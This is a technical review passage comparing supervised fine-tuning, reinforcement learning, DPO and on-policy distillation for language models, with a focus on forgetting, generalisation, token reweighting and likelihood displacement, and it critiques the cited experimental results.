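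Unlikely tokens are not all alike. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, argue that the harm comes mainly from *confident conflicts*, where the model strongly expects one token and the demonstration has another. They identify these with two numbers. One is the probability of the demonstrated token, and the other is the entropy of the model's prediction,

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\,\log P_t(v)$$

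where $P_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many.

Suppose the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1%. If one other token has the remaining 99%, the entropy is about 0.06 and the demonstrated token is a confident conflict. If 99 other tokens have 1% each, the entropy is about 4.6 and the model is uncertain about the next token. In both cases, SFT raises the demonstrated token's logit by 0.99, before multiplying by the learning rate. It also lowers the other token's logit by 0.99 in the confident conflict, but lowers each of the other 99 logits by only 0.01 in the uncertain case.

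Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to very large gradients, but in this example the total change to the logits is only about 1.4 times as large in the conflict case as in the uncertain case. The cases differ more in how far training has to go. In the conflict case, the demonstrated token's logit starts 4.6 below its rival's, and SFT has to keep training until it overcomes that one established preference. In the uncertain case, the two logits start level, so any update towards the demonstrated token puts it ahead.

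A model's own samples contain few such conflicts, because a token with a probability of 1% appears in only 1% of samples at that position. Diao and colleagues plotted token probability against entropy for SFT demonstrations and for the model's own responses. Only the demonstrations had a visible cluster of tokens that were low in both. Many of the conflicting tokens were specific names, rare technical terms or errors in the data.

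One experiment tested whether conflicts cause forgetting by running SFT while ignoring the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. Forgetting nearly disappeared on the benchmarks used. This suggests that a small part of the data causes most of the forgetting, but without a comparison run that ignores an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from removing conflicts and how much from training on fewer tokens.

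There was also less forgetting to prevent than in the other studies. In the main experiment, Diao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions from a much larger Qwen3 model. The average on three general tests fell by 4.6 points, mostly because of a 10.7-point fall on CLUEWSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to in a Chinese sentence. Scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by 0.6 and 1.5 points. The average mathematics score rose only from 68.3 to 69.4.

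Ignoring tokens can also hurt performance. When the researchers dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, the model didn't forget, but its mathematics score was 65.6, lower than before training. They conclude that conflicts contain information the model needs to learn the task. The result doesn't quite support this conclusion, because the rule also drops every token that the model confidently predicted correctly.

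Some conflicts are worth learning from. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that when a developer wants to correct an outdated fact, the model's confident answer has to change. Lin and colleagues give a similar example from the medical data, where the model gave a low probability to the number in a drug conversion factor. That number may be the most useful token in the demonstration, while other unlikely tokens were only a matter of style.

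### How a preference for one wording can change an answer

In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a small mathematical model of classification to study why learning a style can make a language model give wrong answers. Each prompt has one correct meaning out of two possible ones, and the model can express each meaning with several equally good tokens, just as "4" and "four" are both correct answers to 2 + 2. The teacher always gives the correct meaning but prefers some wordings. RL rewards any wording with the correct meaning.

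The classifier outputs the highest-scoring token, so its decision depends on the best wording for each meaning, not on the average. The table shows how learning a style on other prompts could change the classifier's answer to an old prompt whose right answer is "no".

| Wording | Score before | Change from learning the style | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, first wording | 1.0 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
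| No, second wording | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Yes, first wording | 0.8 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| Yes, second wording | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The average score is still 1.0 for "no" and 0.8 for "yes". But the highest single score is now for a "yes", so the classifier gives the wrong answer. This happens because the teacher's preference between wordings is stronger for "yes" than for "no".

Liang and colleagues split each update into a part that changes the meaning and a part that changes the style. For the same prompt and policy, SFT and RL change the meaning in the same direction, and RL's change equals SFT's multiplied by the probability the model already gives the correct meaning. Their style updates differ. If the model starts with no preference among wordings, RL with exact gradients never creates one, while SFT copies the teacher's preference.

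They then prove that this difference can cause forgetting. SFT and RL both start from a model that has mastered an old task and has no preference among wordings. If the new task's prompts are not centred at zero and the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, SFT makes some errors on the old task, at least early in training, while RL makes none.

RL's perfect result depends on the model starting with no preference among wordings. A real language model already prefers some wordings, and Lochab and colleagues showed that RL tends to widen the gaps in probability between equally correct responses. RL from small samples can also create a preference by chance. The theorem still shows that correct demonstrations can cause errors, which is the point in dispute. It also implies that a teacher that used all wordings equally often would not cause this average drift, even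 though its responses would still be off-policy.

This could explain why Gemma lost more than Qwen when Cheng and colleagues trained both on a Qwen teacher's solutions. But the proof covers a linear classifier with fixed representations of each prompt. In a language model, a change of style can also do harm in simpler ways, such as making answers too long or putting them where a checker doesn't search for them.

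### Does SFT only memorise?

Researchers also disagree about whether what a model learns from SFT generalises, that is, carries over to changed versions of the task or to other tasks. The dispute's slogan comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images, using two tasks whose rules they could change.

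In a card game, the model had to combine four cards arithmetically to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to follow directions through city streets, giving its turns as compass directions during training and as left or right in the test. RL and SFT both started from the same model, which had already had some SFT so that it could answer in the required format. The table gives percentage scores under the test rules for the text-only versions.

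| Task | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |

Both methods trained on only one version of each rule, so narrow training data can't explain the whole difference. But a score of 1.3% doesn't necessarily mean the model had forgotten how to navigate. If it kept answering with compass directions, it would fail almost every time, however well it understood the route. RL also gained only a little in the card game.

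Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* whether better data would let SFT generalise as well as RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on other mathematics benchmarks and twelve general reasoning tests. GRPO raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general average from 33.8 to 43.8.

For SFT, they first used one correct solution per problem, from either the stronger Qwen3-14B or the model they had just trained with RL. Both sources produced about the same mathematics scores as RL but lower general reasoning scores, and the RL-trained model was the better source. A mixture of 70% RL-model solutions and 30% Qwen3-14B solutions was better than either source alone. The table shows four of the general tests.

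| | Planning (ACPBench) | Varied reasoning (BBH) | Chinese exams (C-Eval) | Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.3 | 10.9 | 40.1 | 9.2 |
| RL | 50.1 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 45.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 58.0 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 19.4 |
| SFT on the 70/30 mixture | 53.4 | 37.3 | 47.8 | 21.3 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 45.3 | 42.1 | 36.5 | 1.1 |

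The MMLU-Pro scores show how much answer format can affect these comparisons. Most questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. A model that scores 1.1% is probably not giving answers in a format that can be graded. The base model's 9.2% may have the same cause, in which case part of RL's large gain on MMLU-Pro would come from better formatting. On planning, SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions did better than RL.

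Hou and colleagues then increased the amount of data. Their RL run sampled eight responses per problem, so SFT on one solution per problem had used far less data. They built a dataset with as many correct solutions per problem as the RL run had found, about 39,000 in total, and SFT on it generalised almost as well as RL. When they added about 98,000 wrong solutions to match the number of responses in the RL run, SFT generalised as well as RL.

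The researchers suggest that imitating wrong solutions helps because many of them contain sound steps before the error. SFT reinforces those steps, whereas GRPO penalises them along with the error.

With the larger dataset, the best mixture took 90% of its responses from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on this mixture generalised better than RL. This is strong evidence that a model can generalise well from fixed data. It doesn't show that a developer can do without RL, because the RL-trained model generated most of the data.

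The larger datasets may help because they contain a wider variety of solution methods. Hou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them rare. Datasets with more solutions per problem included more of the rare methods. Models trained on larger datasets also used these methods more often on the general reasoning tests and solved more questions with them.

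If variety helps even when the data is fixed, it may also partly explain why resampling prevented forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But Hou and colleagues measured generalisation, not forgetting, and most of their best data came from a model that RL had already changed.

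## Changing the loss while keeping the data fixed

RL weights a response by how likely the model already is to produce it, while SFT gives every demonstration the same weight. If this difference explains why the two methods reinforce different behaviours, a developer should be able to reproduce RL's effects using a fixed set of demonstrations, by weighting each one in the loss as RL would.

### Weighting each token by its probability

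Wu and colleagues, who derived SFT's implicit inverse-probability reward, cancel it with a method they call Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). It multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by the model's current probability for that token, $p_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here sg, for "stop gradient", means training treats the weight as a constant. Because $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, DFT follows the gradient of the token's probability, whereas SFT follows the gradient of its logarithm. This is the same as RL on a one-token task in which the model reads the demonstration up to some position, samples the next token, and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration's.

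SFT raises the demonstrated token's logit by $1-p$, before multiplying by the learning rate, and DFT raises it by $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT push | DFT push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

SFT pushes a token with probability 0.01 about ten times as hard as a token with probability 0.9, whereas DFT pushes the 0.9 token about nine times as hard as the 0.01 token.

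Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged their accuracy over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with SFT and to 11.0% with DFT. On AIME 2024, SFT lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

The derivation applies to whole responses, but the method that works weights individual tokens. When the researchers instead weighted each solution by its full probability, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at 15.8%. A solution of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so its weighted loss is almost zero. RL doesn't have this problem, because a low probability makes a response appear less often but doesn't shrink its gradient when it does appear. DFT's token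 weights therefore substitute for RL's weighting without reproducing it exactly.

### Better mathematics or more concentrated answers?

Wu and colleagues scored each model on 16 sampled answers per problem at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A model that gives odd tokens some probability will occasionally sample one, and one bad token can spoil a long solution. DFT concentrates probability on tokens the model already favours, so it could raise these scores without teaching the model new mathematics.

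One experiment in the DFT paper suggests that much of the gain comes from favouring tokens that are already likely. They sampled four solutions per problem from the initial model, kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones, and trained on those. SFT on such data is self-SFT, and its first update already matches the policy gradient on average, so there is no inverse weight for DFT to cancel. If a position has two acceptable tokens, one at 0.9 and one at 0.01, the first already appears 90 times as often in the data, and DFT multiplies that by another factor of 90. DFT therefore favours likely tokens more strongly than RL does, and it reached 35.4% on average, compared with 24.0% for SFT on the same data and 32.0% for GRPO.

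Li and colleagues got a similar gain from an objective that rewards only more concentrated predictions. They ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, froze the resulting model, and then trained small gates that amplify, shrink or reverse SFT's changes to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. The average mathematics score rose from 15.5% after SFT to 37.8%, compared with 32.8% for DFT. They chose the range of the gates using the test benchmarks, which probably inflates the result, but this seems unlikely to explain a gain of 22 points.

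DFT's advantage also depends on how well the SFT baseline does. *GFT* reports results for the same Qwen model, trained on 100,000 examples from the same dataset. DFT scored 36.4% on AMC 2023, close to the 38.1% that Wu and colleagues found. But SFT scored 31.3%, compared with 18.8% in their tests, so DFT's lead was 5 points instead of 19. On Minerva, DFT's 8-point lead disappeared. Sampling the SFT models at a lower temperature could show how much of the remaining lead comes from concentrating probability. Zhang and colleagues found that RL does more than sharpen a base model's existing preferences, so a method that mainly concentrates probability would reproduce only part of RL's effect.

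### When the unlikely token is the lesson

A model may need to learn tokens to which it currently assigns low probability. Wu and colleagues compared SFT and DFT on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts, because DFT tends to reinforce the model's existing predictions.

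In an idealised case with only two possible tokens and very small steps, DFT takes about 19 times as long as SFT to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, and nearly 1,000 times as long if the probability starts at 0.0001. If a developer stops both methods after one pass through the data, DFT will have hardly taught the model the token that started at 0.0001.

Results on programming conflict. Wu and colleagues report that DFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score from 62.2% to 67.7%, while SFT lowered it to 54.9%. When Li and colleagues trained three other Qwen models on different programming data, DFT beat SFT by 2.6 points on one and trailed it by 1.0 and 5.7 points on the others.

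Li and colleagues describe DFT and several similar methods as SFT with a weight $w \ge 0$ on each token. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is then

$$w\,(1-p)$$

ProFit sets $w$ to 0 for tokens below a probability threshold and to 1 for the rest. Diao and colleagues' entropy-adaptive method sets $w$ to the entropy of the model's prediction, so tokens that contradict a confident prediction have little effect on the update, while tokens where the model is uncertain have more. The table gives average scores after training on mathematics, first over five mathematics tests and then over three general tests.

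| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 10.2 / 25.7 | 10.0 / 39.3 | 22.0 / 43.9 |
| SFT | 15.5 / 31.2 | 21.9 / 41.0 | 20.0 / 48.2 |
| DFT | 32.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 41.0 | 34.7 / 45.6 |
| ProFit | 26.9 / 30.5 | 34.4 / 41.8 | 32.7 / 46.4 |
| Entropy weighting | 14.4 / 32.2 | 22.7 / 41.7 | 19.8 / 48.4 |

DFT and ProFit suppress all unlikely tokens, and both greatly improved the mathematics scores. Entropy weighting does not suppress unlikely tokens at positions where the model is uncertain, and its scores were about the same as SFT's. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from no longer imitating choices the model was unsure about, which again looks like concentration. Every trained model's general score was higher than its initial model's, so these scores can't be used to tell whether any of the methods prevents forgetting.

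### Importance weights and drift

A more principled way to choose the weights starts from the expected reward $J$. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the distribution that produced the demonstrations and $q$ any other distribution over responses. Since $u \ge 1 + \ln u$ for every positive $u$, setting $u = \pi_\theta(y)/q(y)$ gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\, r(y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \text{terms that don't depend on } \theta$$

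Importance-weighted SFT, which Qin and Springenberg proposed in 2025, maximises a bound of this kind. If $q$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary SFT on correct responses. A response that is twice as likely under $q$ as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gets a weight of 2. As $q$ gets closer to the model being trained, the update gets closer to the policy gradient, but the weights become more uneven, so a few demonstrations can dominate the update.

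Even ideal weights can't add a response the dataset lacks, so the weighted update equals the policy gradient only if the demonstrations cover every correct response the model might sample.

Wu and colleagues found that DFT scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than importance-weighted SFT on four models and 2.5 points lower on the fifth. They trained for one epoch, which differs from the importance-weighted method's original settings.

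Zhu, Su and colleagues show that DFT fits the same framework, with a $q$ that favours demonstrations the model already finds likely. They prove that this gives a tighter bound than SFT does, but they also identify a feedback loop. Training makes the likely demonstrations more likely, which raises their weight further, so the model learns from a shrinking part of the data and drifts away from where it started. Their remedy, Anchored SFT, adds a KL penalty:

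$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The penalty pushes each token's logit back by $\lambda$ times the amount its probability has moved since the start.

The method was tested on medical questions with Llama-2-7B and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average accuracy after training on 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

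| | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

With 10,000 medical examples, DFT left the model worse than before training, while Anchored SFT added more than 10 points. Oddly, token weighting and the KL penalty each did worse than plain SFT in this setting, but together they did much better. Guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so some of these models scored barely above chance, and a small change in how they choose an option could change their scores a lot.

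Other researchers' results for Anchored SFT are less consistent. In *GFT*, it averaged 43.6% across the six mathematics tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, below plain SFT's 46.8%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, it averaged 58.5%, compared with 53.6% for SFT and 58.8% for GRPO.

### Limiting how far each token moves

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, take a different idea from RL, which is to clip the updates. They compare the demonstrated token's current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$:

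$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})}, \qquad \text{maximise } \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\epsilon)$$

The gradient is $\rho_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ until the ratio passes $1+\epsilon$, and zero after that. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token that starts at probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 before its own loss term stops raising it, until the developer refreshes the model copy used in the ratio. The token needs about 16 refreshes to reach 0.5. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit.

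Just after the developer refreshes the copy, the ratio is 1, so the gradient is the same as in SFT. If the developer refreshed the copy after every step, Proximal SFT would be identical to SFT. Proximal SFT therefore keeps SFT's weighting of unlikely tokens and limits how far their probabilities can move between refreshes. Zhu, Xie and colleagues say that Proximal SFT isn't a policy-gradient method.

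The table shows results for two chat models trained on long mathematics solutions. It gives the average score over six mathematics tests, then the score on IFEval, which measures instruction following.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 38.0 / 73.9 | 20.1 / 78.1 |
| SFT | 48.0 / 54.4 | 36.8 / 33.5 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 47.1 / 55.4 | 34.5 / 34.2 |
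| Proximal SFT | 47.0 / 73.0 | 35.9 / 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after an SFT warm-up | 48.2 / 55.1 | 38.4 / 33.1 |

Proximal SFT lost about one point on mathematics and kept most of the ability to follow instructions. This is better evidence of protection against forgetting than any of the token-weighting results. But a short phase of ordinary SFT beforehand removed the benefit, which fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that the worst forgetting starts early. Some of SFT's drop on IFEval may also be due to length, since the test allowed only 4,096 tokens and these models had learned to write long solutions. Smaller updates alone protected Joshi and colleagues' models, so the fairest comparison for Proximal SFT would be SFT at a lower learning rate.

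### The model still reads someone else's text

None of these methods changes the contexts the model is trained on, so a corrected loss can only change how the model learns to continue text that someone else wrote. Li and colleagues note that when SFT is viewed as RL, the formula averages over next tokens from the model, but the text before each token still comes from the demonstration, so the trajectories aren't on-policy.

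For example, if a trained model departs from the kind of text in its demonstrations at 1% of tokens, 63% of its responses will depart at least once in the first 100 tokens. After a departure, the model is continuing from text unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. RL samples and scores such continuations.

Nonnegative weights also can't be used to train a model directly to avoid a response. Li and colleagues prove that these weights can shrink or enlarge the push towards a demonstrated token but can't reverse it. Training on one token may still lower another's probability through shared parameters, but the developer doesn't control that effect. To make a response less likely deliberately, the developer needs data that includes bad examples.

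### When the preferred response loses probability

For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the update direction in direct preference optimization (DPO) is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^-)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective ties the model to its starting point. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.02 by the time $m$ reaches 4, so DPO loses interest in a pair as the gap widens. The weight depends only on how far the gap has moved. As in SFT, a pair gets a full update at the start even if the model would almost never write either response.

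In a model with a separate logit for each response, the preferred response's logit goes up, the rejected one's goes down by the same amount, and the others don't change, so the preferred response always gains probability. In a real model, responses share parameters, so the preferred response can lose probability.

Suppose a person prefers a short summary to a long one, and the main difference that the model can adjust is a general tendency to be brief. A third, uselessly short summary isn't in the data. If the update raises the logits in proportion to brevity, the result could look like this:

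| Response | Brevity | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary (preferred) | 1 | 30% | +1 | 9% |
| Long summary (rejected) | 0 | 30% | 0 | 3% |
| Uselessly short summary (not in the data) | 3 | 40% | +3 | 88% |

The preferred summary was as likely as the rejected one and is now 2.7 times as likely, so the DPO loss improves. But both have become much less likely, and most of the probability has moved to a response that was not part of any comparison. Ren and Sutherland have described how DPO can have this effect, known as likelihood displacement, as has Razin, working with a different group from the one that studied vanishing gradients. It may explain Lambert's observation that the log-probabilities of both responses often fall.

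Pushing down an unlikely token can also move probability to text outside the preference pair. If a rejected token has a probability of 0.01 and the most likely token at that position has 0.9, the update lowers the rejected token's logit by 0.99 and raises the most likely token's by 0.9, before scaling. The most likely token gains most of the freed probability, whether or not it leads to a good response.

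Training on a fixed dataset can't correct either problem, because the dataset contains no judgement of the response that became more likely. On-policy training would soon sample the uselessly short summary and give it a low reward. The lack of this feedback may be one reason SimPO, which also learns from fixed pairs, preserved old abilities no better than SFT in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison.

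### Why online preference training does better

Several groups found in 2024 that online preference training did better than offline, but their experiments often changed several things at once. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the source of the responses by using DPO for both online and offline training.

Pythia models were trained to summarise online posts with either offline or online DPO. Offline DPO used a fixed set of human preferences. Online DPO used a reward model trained on the same preferences to score 25 summaries per post, drawn from the model being trained, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as the pair. GPT-4o judged how often the trained models' summaries were better than summaries written by people.

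| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on samples from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on samples from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online runs sampled once and then trained, so their data was on-policy only at the start. Their win rate was still about 6 points higher than that of a single epoch of offline DPO.

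The result is puzzling because sampling from the model adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training produce the same policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They also doubt the usual argument for online training, that a model must practise recovering from its own mistakes, because a language model can't delete a token. Their objection is weaker for models that reason at length, which can write that a step was wrong and try another.

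Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Learning a simple judge takes fewer preferences, and online training only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple judge. Offline DPO searches among all policies, so the same data narrows the choice less. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

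Online DPO's advantage over offline DPO almost disappeared in two experiments that removed the gap in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. With two-word summaries, online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and offline DPO 21.9%. When the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

Neither test rules out other explanations. Two-word summaries leave much less room for probability to move to strange responses outside the data. With a hidden reference, the reward model can't learn to score new summaries accurately, so online training would probably fail even if the theory about simple judges were wrong. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the five others they tested.

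Their argument also doesn't carry over directly to problems whose answers are checked by a program. In the mathematics experiments by Wu and colleagues, DPO on fixed pairs of the initial model's own solutions averaged 23.2%, compared with 28.7% for PPO and 32.0% for GRPO. Online training does add information in this setting, because the program checks every new sample.

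## Replacing fixed responses with the model's own

A corrected loss still trains the model on text it didn't write. Another approach is to train the model on text it writes itself, using information from an outside source such as a demonstration or a stronger model. This needs no reward, so it can show whether RL's effects come from training on the model's own samples or from the reward.

### A score for every token

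In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) samples a response. A teacher model then reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given each token, without generating any text itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report by an AI company, defines each token's advantage as

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

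and uses it in an ordinary RL update. Averaged over the student's possible next tokens, this advantage is minus the reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), at that position.

Suppose the student is solving a word problem and has to choose an operation:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if sampled | Expected push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plus | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.61 |
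| times | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 | +0.53 |
| minus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.08 |

The average advantage is −0.78, and the expected push on each token is the student's probability for that token multiplied by the difference between its advantage and this average. "Minus" gains a little probability because "plus" is losing it.

GRPO gives every token in a wrong solution the same negative advantage, whereas this method lowers the probability of only the tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does. In one of the lab's examples, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as ordinary arithmetic. The tokens that began the mistaken approach received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost none, because it was predictable from the text before it.

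### What it costs to copy a result of RL

Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on another model's responses to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%, a gain of three problems, in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that supervised fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, at 9 to 30 times the compute. This estimate extrapolates a trend and leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

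The lab was following the Qwen3 team, who used on-policy distillation to improve reasoning after an SFT phase. They reported a score of 67.6% on AIME 2024 from RL, which took 17,920 GPU hours, and 74.4% from on-policy distillation, which took 1,800. The developers of MiMo and GLM-5, two model families with technical reports from 2026, also use on-policy distillation in post-training.

Another of the lab's experiments separates finding a strategy from learning it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, while RL had needed 70. Another copy, trained on responses to a single calculus problem, came close to the teacher's score. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so in this run RL had probably changed the model's general habits more than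 its knowledge of particular techniques.

The lab concludes that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy. That search required the reward, but the copy could learn the strategy without the reward.

### Why a model's own samples can still do harm

The lab also wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. Training Qwen3-8B on the documents made it worse at following instructions, even when the researchers mixed in Qwen3-8B's own responses to general chat prompts. They then ran on-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

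| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The last phase contained no company documents, yet the score on them rose by 5 points. The model probably became better at answering questions with what it had already learned.

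No mixture kept the original IFEval score, not even chat data alone. To test this more directly, the lab sampled responses from Qwen3-32B and ran SFT on all of them. Instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. Chen and colleagues' self-SFT also caused forgetting, but they had kept only correct responses, so their data favoured some behaviours over others, while the lab's unfiltered data favoured none on average.

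The lab suggests that sampling noise may start the damage. At the first step, the expected SFT update on a model's own samples is zero, but no single batch matches the model's probabilities exactly. If a model begins its answers with one of two words, each half the time, only about 20% of batches of 16 will split evenly. The rest push the model towards one word. Once the model has changed, the remaining responses in the fixed dataset are off-policy.

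But being off-policy can't be the whole problem, because the old samples also pull the model back. In a model with a separate logit for each response, the expected push on a response's logit is

$$\pi_0(y) - \pi_s(y)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model that wrote the data and $\pi_s$ the model after $s$ steps. If a response has become too rare, this is positive. Noise is a likelier cause, since each batch can knock the model away again, and a higher learning rate makes each knock larger. This fits the lab's observation that a decaying learning rate stopped the decline, though it didn't restore the lost performance.

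On-policy distillation from an identical teacher avoids this noise. Both models give every token the same probability, so every advantage is zero and even an unrepresentative batch produces no update. SFT would still raise the logit of every sampled token. If the student drifts for some other reason, the teacher corrects it on the text that the student now generates.

### The same model as student and teacher

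A developer who has demonstrations but no stronger model can use the model as its own teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, called self-distillation fine-tuning, and Joshi and colleagues later compared it with SFT. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher is the same network with a prompt that also includes a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own words.

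The method depends on a model being able to infer from one demonstration how it should behave. On a tool-use task, showing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the demonstration raised its accuracy from 42% to 100%. The researchers read 50 of its responses and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests that the model wasn't just copying the right answer from the demonstration. The teacher, which is the model shown the demonstration, was also closer to the initial model than an SFT-trained model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

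The teacher's parameters have to change slowly during training. A frozen teacher gave worse results, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable because small random changes reinforced themselves. The researchers therefore used a moving average of the student's recent parameters.

The table gives accuracy on the new task, then the average over six old benchmarks. "SFT, then restoration" means SFT followed by on-policy distillation from the initial model, the Thinking Machines remedy.

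| | Chemistry | Tool use | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then restoration | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned the most and forgot the least on all three tasks. But the researchers chose each method's settings only by its score on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues also considered how well the model kept its earlier abilities, the gap on chemistry and tool use mostly disappeared.

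When one model learned the three tasks in sequence, self-distillation preserved its performance on earlier tasks, while SFT's gains on each task declined once training moved to the next. The sequence was short, and the published chart rescales every score between the initial accuracy and the best accuracy either method reached, so readers can see what share of a gain survived but not how many percentage points.

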